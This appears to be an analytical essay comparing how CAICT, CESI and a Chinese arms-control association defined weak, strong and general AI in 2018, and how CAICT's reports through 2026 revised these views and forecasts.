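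The argument's conclusion about how much deep learning can do does not follow from its premise about how deep learning works. A language model has a shallow mechanism, predicting the next word, but it can translate, summarise and write computer code because its training text contains examples of all three. Deep Blue had a deeper mechanism, searching many moves ahead, but could only play chess. The comparison with a reflex better supports the conclusion that deep learning did not think as people do. In 2018 the difference between how a system works and how much it can do was easy to miss, since most deep learning products did only one job.

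CAICT and the alliance also argue that theory can neither prove nor refute the possibility of strong AI, because people do not yet know how their own intelligence arises. They conclude that people can find the way only through engineering practice. Ignorance about the brain explains why nobody knew how to build strong AI, but it does not show that theory cannot settle whether strong AI is possible. The brain is evidence that a physical system can produce human intelligence, though not that a digital computer can. Still, the advice to experiment is sound, since engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them properly.

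The volume lists three routes, without ruling out others:

- improving machine learning and deep learning
- brain-inspired AI (类脑智能), which draws on research into how the brain works
- hybrid intelligence based on brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine

Listing deep learning as a route to strong AI is odd, because improving it would not lead there if it could only ever build reflexes. So "only" must refer to deep learning as it was then. The brain-inspired route had barely begun, and CAICT and the alliance reported that brain-like chips were still in the laboratory.

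A person and a machine linked by a brain–computer interface could be very capable together without the machine being strong AI. The volume's examples include a Honda robot that moves when its operator imagines moving a limb, and a University of Rochester experiment in which people used brain signals to switch lights on and off in virtual reality. In both, the machine carries out a person's intention, so most of the intelligence is the person's.

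### Whether AI is dangerous because it is weak

CAICT and the alliance reject the fear that AI will become strong enough to threaten human survival. They attribute AI's safety risks to its being too weak to handle complex situations. Some of their evidence fits this explanation well. For example, they report that face-recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police produced 104 alerts, of which only two were accurate matches.

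But AI can also do harm by working well. A few paragraphs later, the same volume warns that AI will affect highly skilled jobs, because it already comes close to or surpasses experienced doctors at reading medical images. CAICT's security paper of September 2018, in DigiChina's translation, lists malicious use and structural unemployment among the risks of AI. A more capable system is more useful to a malicious user. The claim about weakness is therefore most convincing for accidents involving the systems of the time, and it gives no reason to think that strong AI would be safe if one of the three routes led to it.

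### Strong AI and general intelligence

The industry volume uses "strong AI" to describe how closely a machine's intelligence resembles a person's, whereas general intelligence concerns the range of tasks a machine can handle. A system could have a broad range without being human-like, for example by handling thousands of kinds of task with methods quite unlike human thought.

The security paper treats general AI as a matter of breadth. It calls for a move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence", in DigiChina's translation, at the end of a recommendation for international research on the defects of deep learning, such as its opacity and poor adaptation to uncertain environments. The paper suggests work on brain-like learning and on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. It lists broader AI alongside safer AI as an aim of this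 research, and does not call for machines that think as people do.

Other Chinese institutions treated strong and general AI as the same thing. CESI's standardisation paper of January 2018 did so, as did the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019).

| Source | Weak AI | Strong AI | Link to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESI, January 2018 | Seems intelligent but does not truly reason or solve problems; has no self-awareness | Truly thinks, perceives and is aware of itself | Same as strong AI |
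| CAICT and the alliance, December 2018 | Shallow reflexes, each for one class of tasks | Human-like intelligence | Not stated |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, July 2019 | Simulates particular human abilities, including reasoning | Has consciousness and creativity similar to those of the human brain | Same as strong AI |

These definitions would classify some systems differently. A program that reasons well about one subject could be weak AI under the association's definition, which includes reasoning among the abilities that weak AI can simulate. Under CESI's definition, the classification would depend on whether the reasoning was real. The association also defines superintelligence, which the industry volume leaves unexplained, as future AI that far surpasses the human brain in computing and thinking.

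CESI's account also has problems. CESI concludes that all existing systems are weak because each has a specific function, but its own definition distinguishes weak from strong AI by whether a system truly reasons. It allows for strong AI whose consciousness and reasoning are completely unlike a person's, yet gives "human-like intelligence" (类人智能) as another name for strong AI.

Like the industry volume, CESI starts from how little is known about the brain, but it is more pessimistic about strong AI. It reports a mainstream view that more data and computing power would not produce a qualitative change, and that nobody could build strong AI without first understanding how intelligence works. It adds that most brain scientists expected this understanding to take centuries or millennia, or never to come. CESI saw one way around this, which it thought possible within decades. Engineers could map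 the brain's structure, copy it in new hardware and then train the copy through stimulation from its surroundings. It ruled out doing this on conventional computers. CAICT and the alliance, by contrast, left open the possibility that better deep learning would be enough for strong AI.

### The vocabulary of 2022

The searchable Chinese text of CAICT's *人工智能白皮书（2022年）*, which excludes the diagrams, does not contain the terms "weak AI" or "strong AI". The characters 强人工智能 ("strong AI") occur only in phrases that mean "strengthen" or "enhance" AI. The text does not mention the conditioned reflex either.

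In 2018, CAICT and the alliance included matching or exceeding human intelligence in their definition of AI. CAICT now describes a more modest aim, writing that innovation in specific scenarios (特定场景) has always been the field's goal and driving force. This goal suits a paper about using AI in industry and avoids the question of whether machines can think. CAICT does not say that it has changed its mind about strong AI.

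CAICT touches on breadth when it discusses large pretrained models. After GPT-3, it lists models including Google's Switch Transformer, OpenAI's DALL·E, Huawei's Pangu, Alibaba's M6, and Wudao 2.0 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It reports that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 scored above 90 per cent on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and that the academy's WenLan model beat OpenAI's CLIP by 37 per cent on a collection of paired images and texts. That collection shares WenLan's name, so the test may not have been neutral.

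CAICT expected later models to cover more languages and more types of data, and called this a "useful exploration" (有益探索) toward making AI general-purpose (通用化). The claim is cautious, since a model that accepts text, images and speech may still perform only a few tasks. CAICT also does not mention human-like thought here.

CAICT makes a much bolder claim about the growth of these models, that their training data and parameters (the adjustable values inside them) were growing 300-fold a year. It gives no start or end date, and cites only itself as the source of the accompanying chart. Its later reports show that parameter counts did not keep up this pace. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, according to CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024), a general report on AI development. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), on the AI industry, puts three large Chinese models of 2025 at about a trillion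 each, roughly a sixfold increase in five years.

### General intelligence in CAICT's later reports

CAICT's catalogue for 2023 lists no general paper on AI, so the next one is the report of December 2024. By then CAICT had renamed the white papers in this series "blue books" (蓝皮书).

In the preface to its 2024 report, CAICT wrote that advances in language models, robots and other areas were pushing AI toward the initial stage of general intelligence, which implies that some general intelligence was close. In the first chapter, CAICT described AI slightly differently, as already in the initial stage of moving toward general intelligence, which implies only that progress toward it had begun.

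CAICT's reason is that large models had become broader, moving gradually from "single-task" to "multi-task" intelligence, and that developers could add specialist knowledge to them after training. CAICT also says the models have "emergent" human-like abilities, meaning ones that appear as models grow. It thus returns to the old idea of likeness to people, but without using the term "strong AI".

CAICT has also used "general AI" in a much weaker sense. In a 2024 call for case studies, issued with the organiser of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, it applied the term to AI that runs on users' own devices. It attributed the spread of this technology to smaller models and more powerful devices, neither of which makes a system intelligent across many fields. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of Artificial General Intelligence", 2024), Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University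 of China, observes that technical discussions of the subject lack a consistent definition. The opening chapters of CAICT's 2024 and 2026 reports do not provide one either.

By January 2026 CAICT was less definite about how far off artificial general intelligence was. It wrote that the road there may pass through several uncertain "singularities" (奇点), but did not explain what would count as one. The word usually refers to a point beyond which change becomes too fast to predict, so CAICT was in effect declining to give a timetable.

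It described two shifts already under way. One was from an "era of human data" to an "era of experience", in which models learn by trial and error as well as from examples people have prepared. The other was from AI that "can think" (能思考), a claim that would have been controversial in 2018, to AI that "can do real work" (能实干).

By 2024, improved deep learning had become the main route of the three suggested in 2018. That year CAICT named the combination of large models, large computing power and large data as one of the main possible routes to general intelligence. It treated brain-inspired AI as a route for the medium and long term.

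### Two judgements of 2018 in late 2026

In 2018 CAICT and the alliance expected driver assistance to become standard, but thought that fully driverless cars might not appear for a long time. They were more cautious than the industry. By their own account, most of the companies involved had scheduled mass production of self-driving cars for 2020 to 2025.

In January 2026 CAICT reported that Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set areas or conditions, were in commercial operation. The American company Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. But its cars keep to mapped areas, and roadworks can still cause them trouble. CAICT and the alliance had warned about several hazards, including unusual road conditions.

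Whether the forecast failed depends on what "fully driverless" (完全无人驾驶) meant. If it meant cars that carry passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel, the "long time" lasted less than eight years. But the 2018 volume also reports that Baidu and the coach maker King Long had already begun producing a Level 4 driverless bus, so CAICT and the alliance probably meant something more demanding, such as a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. By that definition, the forecast has not yet failed.

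Their judgement that deep learning lacks logic has held up less well. In 2024 CAICT described how OpenAI had used trial and reward to train its o1 model to work through problems in steps before answering. CAICT called this "slow thinking" and reported that the model could reflect on its answers and correct mistakes, but found that it generalised poorly to more open and complex problems. In January 2026 CAICT again listed weak complex reasoning among the common faults of large models. That assessment was soon out of date, because by late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

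Flexibility is harder to judge. In the January report, CAICT warned that the performance of AI-controlled robots could drop sharply on tasks missing from their training data. This is close to the 2018 criticism that deep learning cannot generalize from one case to others. A system can therefore reason far better than expected in 2018 and still perform poorly in an unfamiliar setting.

These results do not settle the question of strong AI. A car can master driving, a single kind of task, without human-like intelligence. A mathematical proof is better evidence of reasoning, but the industry volume's definition of AI leaves open whether a machine must also think as people do. CESI's definition is stricter because it requires self-awareness, which a machine would not need to produce a correct proof.
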